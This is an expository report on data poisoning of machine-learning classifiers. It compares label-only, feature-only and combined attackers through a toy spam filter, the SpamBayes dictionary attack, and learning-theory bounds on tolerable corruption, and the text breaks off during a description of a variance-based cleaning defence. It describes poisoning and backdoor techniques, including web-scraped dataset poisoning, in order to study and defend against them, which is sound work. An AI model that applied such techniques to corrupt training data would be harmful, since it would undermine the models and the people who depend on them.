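# Data poisoning that alters training features as well as labels

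## What can an attacker change in a training set?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model fail in a way that suits the attacker. It changes the model for as long as the model stays in use. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker feeds misleading inputs to a model already in service, without changing the model itself.

Most work on poisoning concerns supervised learning, where the learner receives examples that already carry the right answer. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$. The features $x$ describe the thing to be judged, such as the pixels of an image or the words of an email, and the label $y$ is the answer: "spam", say, or a price. Training is a search through a family of functions $h$ for one whose predictions $h(x)$ come close to the labels. The training loss measures how far off the predictions are, on average,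 over the $n$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The user of a model cares about its test error, the share of wrong answers on examples it has never seen. A low training loss is evidence of a low test error only if the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe poisoning as an attack on this condition in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. The attacker inserts, edits or removes training points, so the learner fits a distribution different from the one the model will face in use.

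An attacker with no limits could make the learner adopt any function, as the same survey notes, so every serious study imposes some limits. Studies can limit how many examples the attacker controls and whether the attacker may change only the labels, only the features, or both.

### Three attackers and one small inbox

Take an invented spam filter that trains on eight messages. The four legitimate ones contain the word pairs meeting–agenda, meeting–invoice, invoice–delivery and agenda–delivery. The four spam messages contain prize–click, prize–pills, click–pills and prize–click again. The filter scores each word $w$ with the formula that SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter, applies as its first step:

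$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the same share among the legitimate messages. A score of 0 means that the word occurs only in legitimate mail, a score of 1 that it occurs only in spam. (SpamBayes goes on to smooth these scores and combine them into a verdict on the whole message.)

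Suppose each attacker controls the same single example, the last spam message, prize–click. The label-only attacker can only mark it as legitimate. The features-only attacker must keep the "spam" label but can rewrite the text, and puts in all four legitimate words. The attacker who can change both writes a message containing prize, click, pills and a brand name new to the filter, and marks it as legitimate.

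| Attacker | meeting, agenda, invoice, delivery | prize, click | pills | new brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | absent |
| labels only | 0 | 0.77 | 1 | absent |
| features only | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | absent |
| both | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

An attacker who can change only labels can affect only the words already in the message. An attacker who can change only features can make every legitimate word look more like spam by altering one message, but cannot make the filter more lenient toward spam, because the label is fixed. Only an attacker who can change both can make the filter treat an advertiser's brand name as a sign of legitimate mail. The label-only attacker's effect also depends on which message is relabelled. If that attacker could have chosen the meeting–invoice message and flipped it to spam, those two words would have risen to 0.375, while agenda and delivery would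 have stayed at 0.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested an attack like the one in the features-only row on SpamBayes itself. The attacker could write any email body but no headers, and the victim would always train on the attack mail as spam. They filled each attack message with about 90,000 words common on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, about 101 added to 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They considered the fixed label a limitation, writing that attack mail filed as legitimate could enable stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox, as happens in the last row of the table.

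### Where the distinction comes from

The division into label manipulation and input manipulation goes back to the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, later presented at the 2018 IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. In label manipulation, the attacker can change only the labels and has to find the most harmful ones. In input manipulation, the attacker can corrupt the training points' features as well as their labels. According to the survey, the works in this second category assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training set. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues repeat the division almost unchanged in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018). They call the attacker who can manipulate inputs "more powerful" and also assume that this attacker knows the algorithm, but they don't mention knowledge of the training set.

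The assumption that an attacker knows the victim's training data applies more to the papers under review than to feature editing in general. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues and one of the works the survey refers to, makes this assumption, but concedes that it is generally unrealistic and defends it as a worst case. The attacker who sent SpamBayes users emails full of dictionary words needed to know little beyond the victim's language, so editing features doesn't always require knowing the training data.

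Later papers divide the categories differently and use similar terms for different things. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label modification, input modification and data modification. Its "input modification" changes features but keeps the original labels, so what Papernot and colleagues called "input manipulation" is closest to its "data modification". *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) has the same three classes but calls them label, feature and data manipulation. From here on, this report uses "input manipulation" in the older sense, in which the attacker can change both features and labels.

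One model can also describe all three attackers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) lets the attacker modify up to a fixed number of training samples, with one cap on the change in features and another on the change in labels. If the label cap is zero, the attacker can change only features, and if the feature cap is zero, the attack is label flipping. The paper also considers a less restricted attacker who replaces samples with arbitrary points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) covers the label-only case, where every poisoned example keeps its $x$ and has label either $y$ or $-y$.

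Features-only poisoning is often called "clean-label poisoning", but in a clean-label attack the label must also look right to a person. The features-only message in the toy inbox does not qualify, since a reader would see four office words marked as spam. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes clean-label attacks as slight, imperceptible perturbations that preserve what the input means. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, points out that a clean-label example can survive an inspection that would expose a flipped label at once.

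### Who holds which access

An attacker working as a hired annotator can change only the labels, because the texts or images arrive finished. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, meaning that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. NIST adds that the attacker may need to poison a large percentage of the samples to degrade the model as a whole.

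Other attackers can submit content but don't choose its label. Spammers are one example. NIST gives another from malware detection, where attackers can upload files to threat-intelligence platforms and antivirus signatures or another outside method then determine the labels. These attackers can often predict the label. The SpamBayes attack, for example, relied on the expectation that the victim would correctly mark the dictionary emails as spam.

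Web scraping widens this group considerably. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) observes that outsiders can place corrupted data on the web and wait for bots to harvest it. *SAGE* cites earlier work finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million examples, by buying expired domains that the dataset still indexed.

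Contributors who submit both the content and its label can change either one. The standard example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. Goldblum and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a malicious participant there controls features, labels and updates, though that participant sees only a small part of the training data and does not know what the other users hold. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* justifies its choice of attacker with a less obvious example, industrial sensors. Few suppliers make these devices and many share the same weakness, so an intruder can compromise each additional one with very little extra effort. Cinà and colleagues report a crude precedent outside the laboratory, in which a group of extremists tried to poison Google's image search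 by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic tag. The group only had to choose the pictures and the tag, without altering the images themselves.

Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish "data injection" from "data modification". In data injection, the attacker can add examples but has no access to the existing ones. In data modification, the attacker has full access to the training data before training begins, and so can add, alter or delete examples. An attacker who injects examples from scratch necessarily chooses their features, but the honest examples stay in the set and counteract the injected ones.

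Attackers also differ in how much control they have over features. An intruder may write numbers directly into the feature vectors that the learner reads, while a spammer writes an email that the victim's software turns into features. Papernot and colleagues call the spammer's situation indirect poisoning and illustrate it with Polygraph, a tool that generated signatures for computer worms. The attackers had no direct control over Polygraph's processed data, so they added noise to the worm's network traffic, chosen to make the signatures include parts irrelevant to the worm.

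### What the attacker wants, and how to count the price

Poisoning attacks commonly have one of three goals. An indiscriminate attack raises the overall test error, as the dictionary emails did. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on inputs chosen in advance. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered as spam, and so sends the victim spam containing the rival's company, product and staff names. In their test of this attack, guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, while the model behaves normally on other inputs. The attacker must also place the trigger in the test input, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature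 that require control of both training and test data.

How useful it is to control labels or features depends on the attacker's goal. NIST remarks that a targeted attack is almost trivial with control of the labels, because the attacker can insert several samples with the desired wrong label. This is why researchers study targeted attacks mostly in the clean-label setting. NIST classifies inserting such samples as label flipping, but an attacker who inserts a sample also chooses its features. An attacker who could change only labels would need the training set to already contain something close to the target. Backdoor attacks usually change both features and labels. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker takes a random subset of the training images, adds a computed disturbance to each and changes all their labels to one target class. But Zhao and colleagues mention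 a method that plants a backdoor by changing only labels.

Attack budgets are hard to compare because papers measure them differently. The corruption rate η is the attacker's share of the whole training set, so adding $n_p$ poisoned points to $n$ clean ones gives $\eta = n_p/(n + n_p)$. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* uses this convention, but other papers divide by the number of clean points alone. With 10,000 clean examples and 3,000 poisoned ones, the rate is 23% under the first convention and 30% under the second, and a 50% attack under the first is a "100%" attack under the second. When the attacker replaces examples, as in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, the set keeps its size and each poisoned example also removes a clean one. Theorists often assume instead that the attacker controls each example with probability η, which on a large dataset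 gives about the same share. Certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a budget can do more than a stated amount of harm, commonly express the budget as an absolute number of examples.

These counts don't measure how much the attacker put into each example. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that 204 attack emails from the Usenet version of their dictionary attack made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset. An attacker can change only one label per example but may be able to change tens of thousands of features, unless the study caps those changes or the defender checks for them. Attacks that poison the same number of examples can therefore involve very different amounts of tampering.

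With the same η, knowledge and choice of examples, an attacker who controls both features and labels can produce every training set that a labels-only attacker can, by leaving the features alone. The worst outcome the first attacker can cause is therefore at least as bad, which makes that attacker at least as strong. Labels-only and features-only attackers can't be ranked this way, because each can produce training sets that the other cannot. The advantage of controlling both may also be zero. In a two-class problem, for example, flipping each label with probability one half removes all the information the labels carry about the features, so changing the features as well can do little more harm. At corruption rates of a few per cent, the size of the advantage depends on the learner and on how the corrupted examples are chosen. The oldest mathematical results cover the case where they are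 chosen at random.

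## How much corruption can a learner tolerate when the corrupted examples are picked at random?

Learning theorists worked on corrupted training data in the mid-1980s, two decades before the SpamBayes experiments. Their framework was probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. It assumes a target rule $f$ that gives every input its correct label. The learner knows only that $f$ belongs to a certain class of rules, for example all the rules that separate two groups of points with a straight line. Inputs follow a distribution $D$, which the learner doesn't know and which may take any form. The learner receives examples $(x, f(x))$, with each $x$ an independent draw from $D$, and outputs a hypothesis $h$, its best guess at the rule. In this notation, the test error of $h$ is

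$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq f(x)\big]$$

A PAC learner must bring this error below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible true rule in the class and every $D$. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition allows both some error and some chance of failure. A learner may never see some very rare inputs, so it can't be guaranteed to find a perfect rule. An unlucky sample may also misrepresent $D$, so even a good rule isn't certain.

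### An adversary who gets random turns

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, added errors to this model. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how high an error rate any learner could tolerate. Under malicious noise, each example has an independent probability η of coming from an adversary and is otherwise honest. The adversary can submit any pair $(x, y)$, including an $x$ that would never occur in the honest data. It has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li justified these pessimistic assumptions with the example of hardware faults, which may be rare but can corrupt data in unpredictable ways.

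Because the corrupted examples are picked at random, the adversary can't choose which honest examples to remove. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest picturing a dataset of $(1-\eta)n$ honest examples to which the adversary adds $\eta n$ examples. This is close to data injection, and they note that the study of such noise is closely related to data poisoning.

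### Two rules that no learner can tell apart

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε against this adversary unless

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Two inputs are enough to see why. Suppose $D$ produces an input $x_1$ with probability ε and another input $x_0$ the rest of the time. The learner has to decide between two rules, A and B. Both give $x_0$ the label 0, but A gives $x_1$ the label 1 and B gives it the label 0. A learner that gets $x_1$ wrong has an error of ε, so it has missed the target. The adversary therefore uses every turn to submit $x_1$ with the wrong label. The learner then sees each kind of example with these probabilities:

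| Example | If A is the true rule | If B is the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_0, 0)$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| $(x_1, 1)$ | $(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon$ | $\eta$ |
| $(x_1, 0)$ | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon$ |

The examples at $x_0$ are equally common under both rules and so carry no information about which one is true. The two columns become identical when honest and corrupted examples at $x_1$ are equally common, which means

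$$\eta = \varepsilon(1-\eta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \eta(1+\varepsilon) = \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

At this rate the learner receives the same stream of examples whether A or B is true. If it predicts the right label for $x_1$ with probability 95% under A, it predicts the wrong one with probability 95% under B. A higher corruption rate can't help the learner, because the adversary can submit uncorrupted examples on some of its turns to bring the effective rate back down to the limit.

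For a target error of ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or 9.1%. Out of 1,100 examples, the adversary controls about 100 and the other 1,000 are honest. About 900 of the honest examples are at $x_0$ and 100 are at $x_1$, all correctly labeled. The adversary puts all its examples at $x_1$ with the wrong label, which ties the vote there at about 100 to 100. With 1.1 million examples, the vote would still be tied, at about 100,000 to 100,000.

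Kearns and Li's own proof is slightly longer, because their learner requests positive and negative examples from separate sources and the adversary has to disguise both. It needs four inputs: one that both rules accept, one that both reject, one that only the first accepts, and one that only the second accepts. The limit applies to any class with two such rules, which includes practically every class of interest. The proof makes no assumptions about the learner's computing time, sample size or form of hypothesis.

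Papernot and colleagues cite this bound when they introduce poisoning, and give the limit for 90% accuracy as "less than 10%", rounded from 9.1%. The 10% figure is exact if one counts the poison as a fraction of the clean data, since $\eta/(1-\eta) = \varepsilon$ at the limit.

The same equation gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee at a known corruption rate. Blanc and colleagues state it as η/(1 − η) for hypotheses that always give the same answer to the same input, and add that randomised hypotheses can do better. In the example with two inputs, a hypothesis could decide its answer to $x_1$ by a fresh coin toss each time. It would be wrong on half of those occasions under either rule, so its error would be ε/2 rather than ε. Randomising therefore lowers the minimum error, but that error still grows in proportion to the corruption.

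Learners can also get reasonably close to the limit, if computing time is no object. Kearns and Li showed that it is enough to search the class for a rule that disagrees with as few training examples as possible. With a large enough sample, this works whenever η is below ε/4. Closer to the limit, the learner needs more and more data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* considers a corruption rate that falls short of ε/(1 + ε) by a small gap Δ. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the learner then needs at least on the order of

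$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. (For halfspaces, the rules that split the space of inputs with a flat boundary, it is about the number of features.) Ignoring constant factors, and with ε = 0.1 and $d$ = 10, a gap of one percentage point requires 2,000 examples and a gap of a tenth of a point requires 110,000.

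### The same adversary without control of the features

Now suppose the adversary gets the same random turns but can change only the label. For example, hostile annotators might make up a share η of the workforce on a platform that assigns items at random. With ε = 0.1 and 1,100 examples, about 110 are at $x_1$. The adversary still has 100 turns, but only about 10 fall on examples at $x_1$. It flips all 10, and the vote there is 100 to 10 in favour of the correct label. Its other 90 turns have no effect because they fall on $x_0$, where the two rules agree and the learner already knows the answer.

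The majority label at $x_1$ would stay correct even if $x_1$ were much rarer. If $x_1$ made up one example in a thousand, a label-only adversary with random turns would still control only one in eleven of those examples. It could produce a tie only by controlling half of the whole dataset, because it can't choose which inputs it corrupts. An adversary who controls features can put all of its corrupted examples at a single input.

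Learning theorists call the label-only adversary's effect Massart noise. In the usual definition, the label of each input $x$ flips with a probability $\eta(x)$ that can vary between inputs but never exceeds η. The adversary sets $\eta(x)$ by choosing how often to flip the label when it gets a turn at $x$. If it always flips the label, $\eta(x) = \eta$, and if it never does, $\eta(x) = 0$. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) traces an equivalent model to the computer scientist Robert Sloan, who defined it in 1988 as "malicious misclassification noise". In Sloan's version, an adversary controls the label with probability η, and the label is correct otherwise.

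Real datasets rarely contain the same input many times, so a learner can't usually take a vote at each one. It can still look for the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest examples. The true rule $f$ disagrees with the observed label $y$ only where the adversary has flipped it. Any other rule $h$ disagrees with probability $1-\eta(x)$ at the inputs where it differs from $f$, and does no better than $f$ elsewhere. Therefore

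$$\Pr[h(x)\neq y] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y] \;\geq\; (1-2\eta)\,\Pr[h(x)\neq f(x)]$$

If η is below one half, the right-hand side is positive for every rule that differs from $f$ on inputs that occur. In the worked example, a rule that is wrong about $x_1$ scores at least (1 − 2/11) × 0.1, or 8.2 percentage points, lower than the true rule. That minimum gap is 90 of the 1,100 examples. The learner only needs enough data to detect a gap of this size.

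How much data is that? Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cite a known result that on the order of $d/\tau^2$ examples suffice to find a rule whose disagreement with the noisy labels is within τ of the best possible. Setting τ to ε(1 − 2η) turns this into a guarantee about the true rule:

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

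If the adversary can change only labels, the learner can therefore reach any accuracy at any corruption rate below 50%, although by this formula a rate of 45% requires 100 times as much data. If the adversary also controls features, the tolerable rate falls with the target error ε, from 9.1% at ε = 0.1 to 0.99% at ε = 0.01.

Kearns and Li drew a similar contrast, but with a milder kind of label noise. Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had introduced a few years earlier, flips every label with the same probability η and involves no adversary. Malicious noise differs from it in two ways, since the errors are deliberate and also extend to the features. Massart noise and malicious noise both involve an adversary who can corrupt only randomly picked examples, so any difference in tolerance between them comes from control of the features.

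The difference between random and adversarial corruption disappears when a learner trains only on positive examples, as an anomaly detector does when it sees only supposedly normal traffic. A labelling mistake then puts a negative input among the positives. Kearns and Li showed that for such learners the limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies even to random classification noise. In their construction, all the negative examples are at the single most damaging input, so every random mistake adds the same example an adversary would have chosen. The proof assumes that the learner knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. For many of the same classes, a learner that sees both positive and negative examples can tolerate random noise rates close to one half.

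### What efficient algorithms can do

Searching a class for the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples can take impractically long. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with quantities such as the number of features and 1/ε. Most work on efficient algorithms under such noise concerns halfspaces, where the two adversaries differ less clearly.

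Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces to the best possible accuracy under random classification noise, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that the learner knows the noise's average effect on each label in advance and can correct for it. Under Massart noise, the learner lacks this knowledge because the flipping rate depends on the input in a way that only the adversary knows. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) calls the Massart model more realistic because some inputs are in practice easier to mislabel than others.

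Efficient learning under Massart noise was an open problem for three decades. Sloan raised it in 1988 for disjunctions, rules of the form "this feature or that one", which are a simple kind of halfspace. As late as 2018, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that could get the error for disjunctions down to 49%, one point better than tossing a coin, even when each input's label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

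Diakonikolas and colleagues solved this in 2019. Their algorithm scores a candidate boundary by penalising each mislabelled point in proportion to its distance from the boundary and giving a smaller reward for each correct one. With λ setting the size of the reward, the average score at an input $x$ works out as

$$\big(\text{error rate at } x - \lambda\big)\times \text{distance of } x \text{ from the boundary}$$

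The algorithm sets λ close to η. The true boundary has an error rate of at most η everywhere, so its total score is zero or less, up to a small tolerance. The boundary with the lowest score must score at least as low. It may still misclassify many points near it, but among the points beyond a certain distance its error rate can't exceed λ by much, or its total score would be positive. The algorithm uses that boundary to classify the distant points, sets them aside and starts again with the rest. It ends up with a list of boundaries, each used to classify points in its own region.

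The algorithm can bring its error as close to η as desired, but this error counts disagreements with the noisy labels. Measured against the true rule, the error can be up to about 2η. At a corruption rate of 9.1%, the algorithm therefore guarantees an error of at most about 18%, while a learner with unlimited computing time could get as close to zero as its data allowed. Even when the adversary also controls the features, a learner with unlimited time can approach an error of 10%.

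Diakonikolas and Kane then gave strong evidence that efficient algorithms can't do much better. They studied statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, not individual examples. Nearly all known learning methods are of this kind or have a version that is. The main exception is Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations. They proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η for halfspaces under Massart noise. The limit depends on η, the highest flip rate allowed at any input, even when the adversary flips so few labels that the average share of wrong ones shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

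Both results allow any distribution of inputs, but efficient algorithms do much better when the distribution is well behaved. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a line of work, going back to 2015, on polynomial-time algorithms for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Diakonikolas and Kane list later algorithms that reach the best possible error for broader families of distributions. In practice, it isn't known whether the data meet such a condition, so the algorithm in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) tests the assumption about the distribution. Its guarantee holds whenever it then outputs a hypothesis. Such a test suits the label-only adversary particularly well, because that adversary leaves the training features unchanged.

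Guarantees are weaker when the adversary controls features as well as labels. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, reports that the efficient general method of Kearns and Li, which makes no assumption about the distribution, tolerates a corruption rate η on the order of ε/$d$ for halfspaces, where ε is the target error and $d$ is the number of features. The error it guarantees is therefore on the order of $d$ times η, compared with at most about 2η for the label-only adversary. A spam filter may have tens of thousands of features, which would make this guarantee almost worthless.

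Better-behaved inputs again help a great deal. Shen's own analysis covers log-concave distributions, which include the normal and exponential distributions. For these, an efficient algorithm can tolerate a corruption rate proportional to ε, within a constant factor of the absolute limit, using a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. An earlier group of researchers designed the algorithm, which approaches the boundary in stages. At each stage it collects inputs near its current guess, reduces the weight of outliers until the set is no more spread out than clean data should be, and then refits the boundary. The weighting step would be unnecessary against an adversary that could change only labels, since it couldn't create outliers. Even with these inputs, the learner's error stays proportional to η, whereas under Massart noise an efficient learner with well-behaved inputs can get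 arbitrarily close to the true rule.

### What the limit leaves open

The limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to guarantees that must hold for every distribution, so the proof uses the distribution most favorable to the adversary. In that distribution, the one input where the two rules differ has probability exactly ε. Suppose instead that this input, $x_1$, makes up 30% of the honest data. At a corruption rate of 9.1%, about 27% of all training examples are at $x_1$ with the correct label and 9% are there with the wrong one, so the learner can easily tell which label is correct. The adversary would need a rate of 0.3/1.3, or 23%, to make the two labels equally common there. A real dataset whose classes are far apart may also tolerate far more corruption than the formula suggests, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

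A dataset can be unsafe even if its corruption rate is below the limit. The theorem gives a limit for the best possible learner, and an ordinary learner may fail at a much lower corruption rate. A learner with a low overall error can also be wrong on a particular input. In the example with two inputs, if $x_1$ has a probability of only 0.1%, the adversary can make it ambiguous using about 0.1% of the training set. This hardly affects the test error, but it may be enough for a targeted attack.

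The label-only adversary's weakness depends on its turns coming at random. If it could choose which examples to corrupt, it would need to flip only 55 of the 110 labels at $x_1$ to produce a tie. That is 5% of the dataset, less than the 9.1% that the adversary with control of the features needed when its turns came at random.

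## Does feature control still matter when the attacker picks which examples to corrupt?

An attacker with write access to a stored dataset can read every example and choose the most harmful ones to corrupt, rather than being limited to a random subset. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the standard model of this attacker. The learner asks for $n$ examples. The adversary draws them from the distribution $D$ with correct labels, inspects them all, and then replaces a fraction of about η with any pairs $(x, y)$. It knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm. Later papers also call nasty noise "strong contamination" or "bounded contamination".

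In the label-only counterpart, the adversary still picks its examples but can only flip their labels. This is almost the same as adversarial label noise, the subject of agnostic learning, where the adversary chooses in advance a noisy version of the true rule that is wrong on a fraction η of the inputs, and that version labels the learner's examples. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) cites a recent proof that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in data and computing time.

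### Half the labels at one input

The label-only attack that tied the vote in the two-input example also works at other corruption rates. Take two rules that disagree only at one input $x^*$, and let $x^*$ have probability 2η. The attacker flips half of the labels there, which uses its whole budget of η. Each label then appears equally often at $x^*$, whichever rule is true. A deterministic hypothesis gives only one answer at $x^*$, so it is wrong there under one of the two rules and has error 2η.

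Bshouty and colleagues proved that no deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise, where η is the corruption rate. Blanc restates the argument and gives the same limit for an attacker who can change only labels. At a corruption rate of 5%, either attacker can force an error of 10%. An attacker who controls features but can corrupt only randomly selected examples can force η/(1 − η), or 5.3%. In the worst case, then, choosing which examples to corrupt helps an attacker more than controlling their features.

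What could the attacker add by editing features as well? Against a deterministic learner with unlimited computing time, almost nothing. Suppose the learner searches its class for the rule that agrees with the most training examples. The true rule disagrees with at most ηn of them, because only the corrupted ones can contradict it. The winning rule $h$ therefore disagrees with at most ηn as well. In the worst case all of those disagreements are with honest examples, and $h$ is also wrong about every honest example that the attacker deleted. On the original clean sample, this gives

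$$\text{mistakes of } h \;\leq\; \underbrace{\eta n}_{\text{honest examples still present}} + \underbrace{\eta n}_{\text{honest examples replaced}} = 2\eta n$$

With 1,000 examples and η = 5%, that is 50 mistakes of each kind, or 10% of the sample in total. If the sample is large compared with the VC dimension, every rule's error on the clean sample is close to its test error, so the test error of $h$ is at most about 2η. An attacker who changes only labels can force the same error, so control of features doesn't raise it.

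Papers on agnostic learning often report an error of about η for the same search, because they measure error against the noisy labels rather than the true rule.

### What a randomised rule gains from knowing the inputs

The proof of the 2η limit assumes the hypothesis gives a deterministic answer at $x^*$. Tossing a fresh coin there halves the error to η, as it did under malicious noise. Blanc worked out the best error that randomised hypotheses can guarantee in general. The figures in brackets are for η = 5%.

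| Attacker | Does the learner know the distribution of inputs? | Best deterministic rule | Best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks examples, changes labels | no | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| picks examples, changes features and labels | no | 2η (10%) | 1.5η (7.5%) |
| picks examples, changes features and labels | yes | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| gets random turns, changes features and labels | no | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | half of that (2.6%) |

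When the attacker picks which examples to corrupt, feature control matters only if the learner doesn't know the input distribution. An attacker who replaces whole examples can raise a randomised learner's error by about η/2 through the examples it adds. The honest examples it deletes make some inputs look rarer than they are, and the learner may be wrong about all of the missing ones, raising its error by up to another η. An attacker who can change only labels leaves the inputs in their true proportions.

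A learner that knows the distribution can detect which inputs have become too rare or too common. For each candidate rule, Blanc's algorithm estimates how much corruption the attacker would have needed to produce the observed data if that candidate were true. The estimate counts both labels that contradict the candidate and inputs that appear in the wrong proportions. The algorithm then looks for a hypothesis whose error, measured against each candidate, is no larger than that candidate's estimate. The true rule is among the candidates and its estimate is about η or less, so the hypothesis has error about η. The learner can use a sufficiently large sample of clean, unlabeled inputs instead of a formula for the distribution.

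The difference between deterministic and randomised rules also matters less in practice than the table suggests. When η is 5%, the 2η attack needs a single input that makes up 10% of the data, and few real datasets contain one. Where no input is that common, a learner can make the random choice for each input once, in advance, and keep the result. Blanc shows that this turns a randomised rule into a deterministic one with about the same error.

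### When the learner also has to be fast

So far the learner has had unlimited computing time. Finding the halfspace that agrees with the most examples is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the inputs can follow any distribution, an attacker who picks which examples to corrupt can defeat fast learners just by flipping labels. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, say that learning halfspaces under such label noise is believed to be intractable. For malicious noise, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, cite evidence that an efficient algorithm can barely beat a coin toss, even when η is a tiny constant. Under Massart noise, where chance decides which labels the attacker may flip,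 an efficient algorithm can still guarantee an error of about 2η. Picking the examples therefore makes a large difference even when the attacker can't change the features.

Fast algorithms designed to withstand attackers who choose which examples to corrupt assume that the clean inputs follow a known or well-behaved distribution. An attacker who edits features can undermine this assumption by changing the training inputs, whereas a label-only attacker leaves them a genuine sample from $D$.

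The effect is easy to compute for halfspaces. Take a boundary through the origin, perpendicular to a vector $w$ of length 1, with labels 1 and −1. Let the clean inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. If the learner multiplies each input by its label and averages the results, it gets

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \;\approx\; 0.8\,w$$

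so it can read off the direction of $w$ from a simple average. Theorists call the entries of this average the degree-one Chow parameters. If corruption tilts the average by some angle, the resulting halfspace has a test error equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees.

The first case is an attacker who can flip 5% of the labels. To tilt the average away from a direction $u$ perpendicular to $w$, the attacker flips the examples whose product $y_i x_i$ has the largest component along $u$. Under the Gaussian distribution, this moves the average by about 0.21 away from $u$ and reduces its component along $w$ to about 0.72. The resulting tilt is 16 degrees and the error is 9%, regardless of the number of features, provided the learner has enough data.

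An attacker who controls features can cause an error of about 47% by corrupting one example in 10,000. Placing that point at a distance of 100,000 from the origin along $u$ moves the average by 10 and tilts it by 85 degrees. A check on the length of each input would catch this point, but the attacker can also stay within normal lengths. With 10,000 features, a clean Gaussian input has a length of about 100, spread thinly over all directions. If the attacker replaces 5% of the examples with points of length 100 that all lie along $u$, the average moves by 5 and the error is about 45%. With 100 features, the same attack causes an error of about 19%. The damage grows with the number of features because clean inputs get longer, so the attacker can use longer points that still look normal.

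### Removing directions with too much variance

These corrupted points have normal lengths, but together they give the data far too much variance along $u$. The average of $(u\cdot x)^2$ should be 1. In the attack with 10,000 features it is about 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10,000, or 501. A learner that knows what the clean variance should be can use this to clean its data:

1. It finds the direction in which the training inputs have the largest variance, a standard calculation in linear algebra.
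2. If that variance is close to the expected value, it stops.
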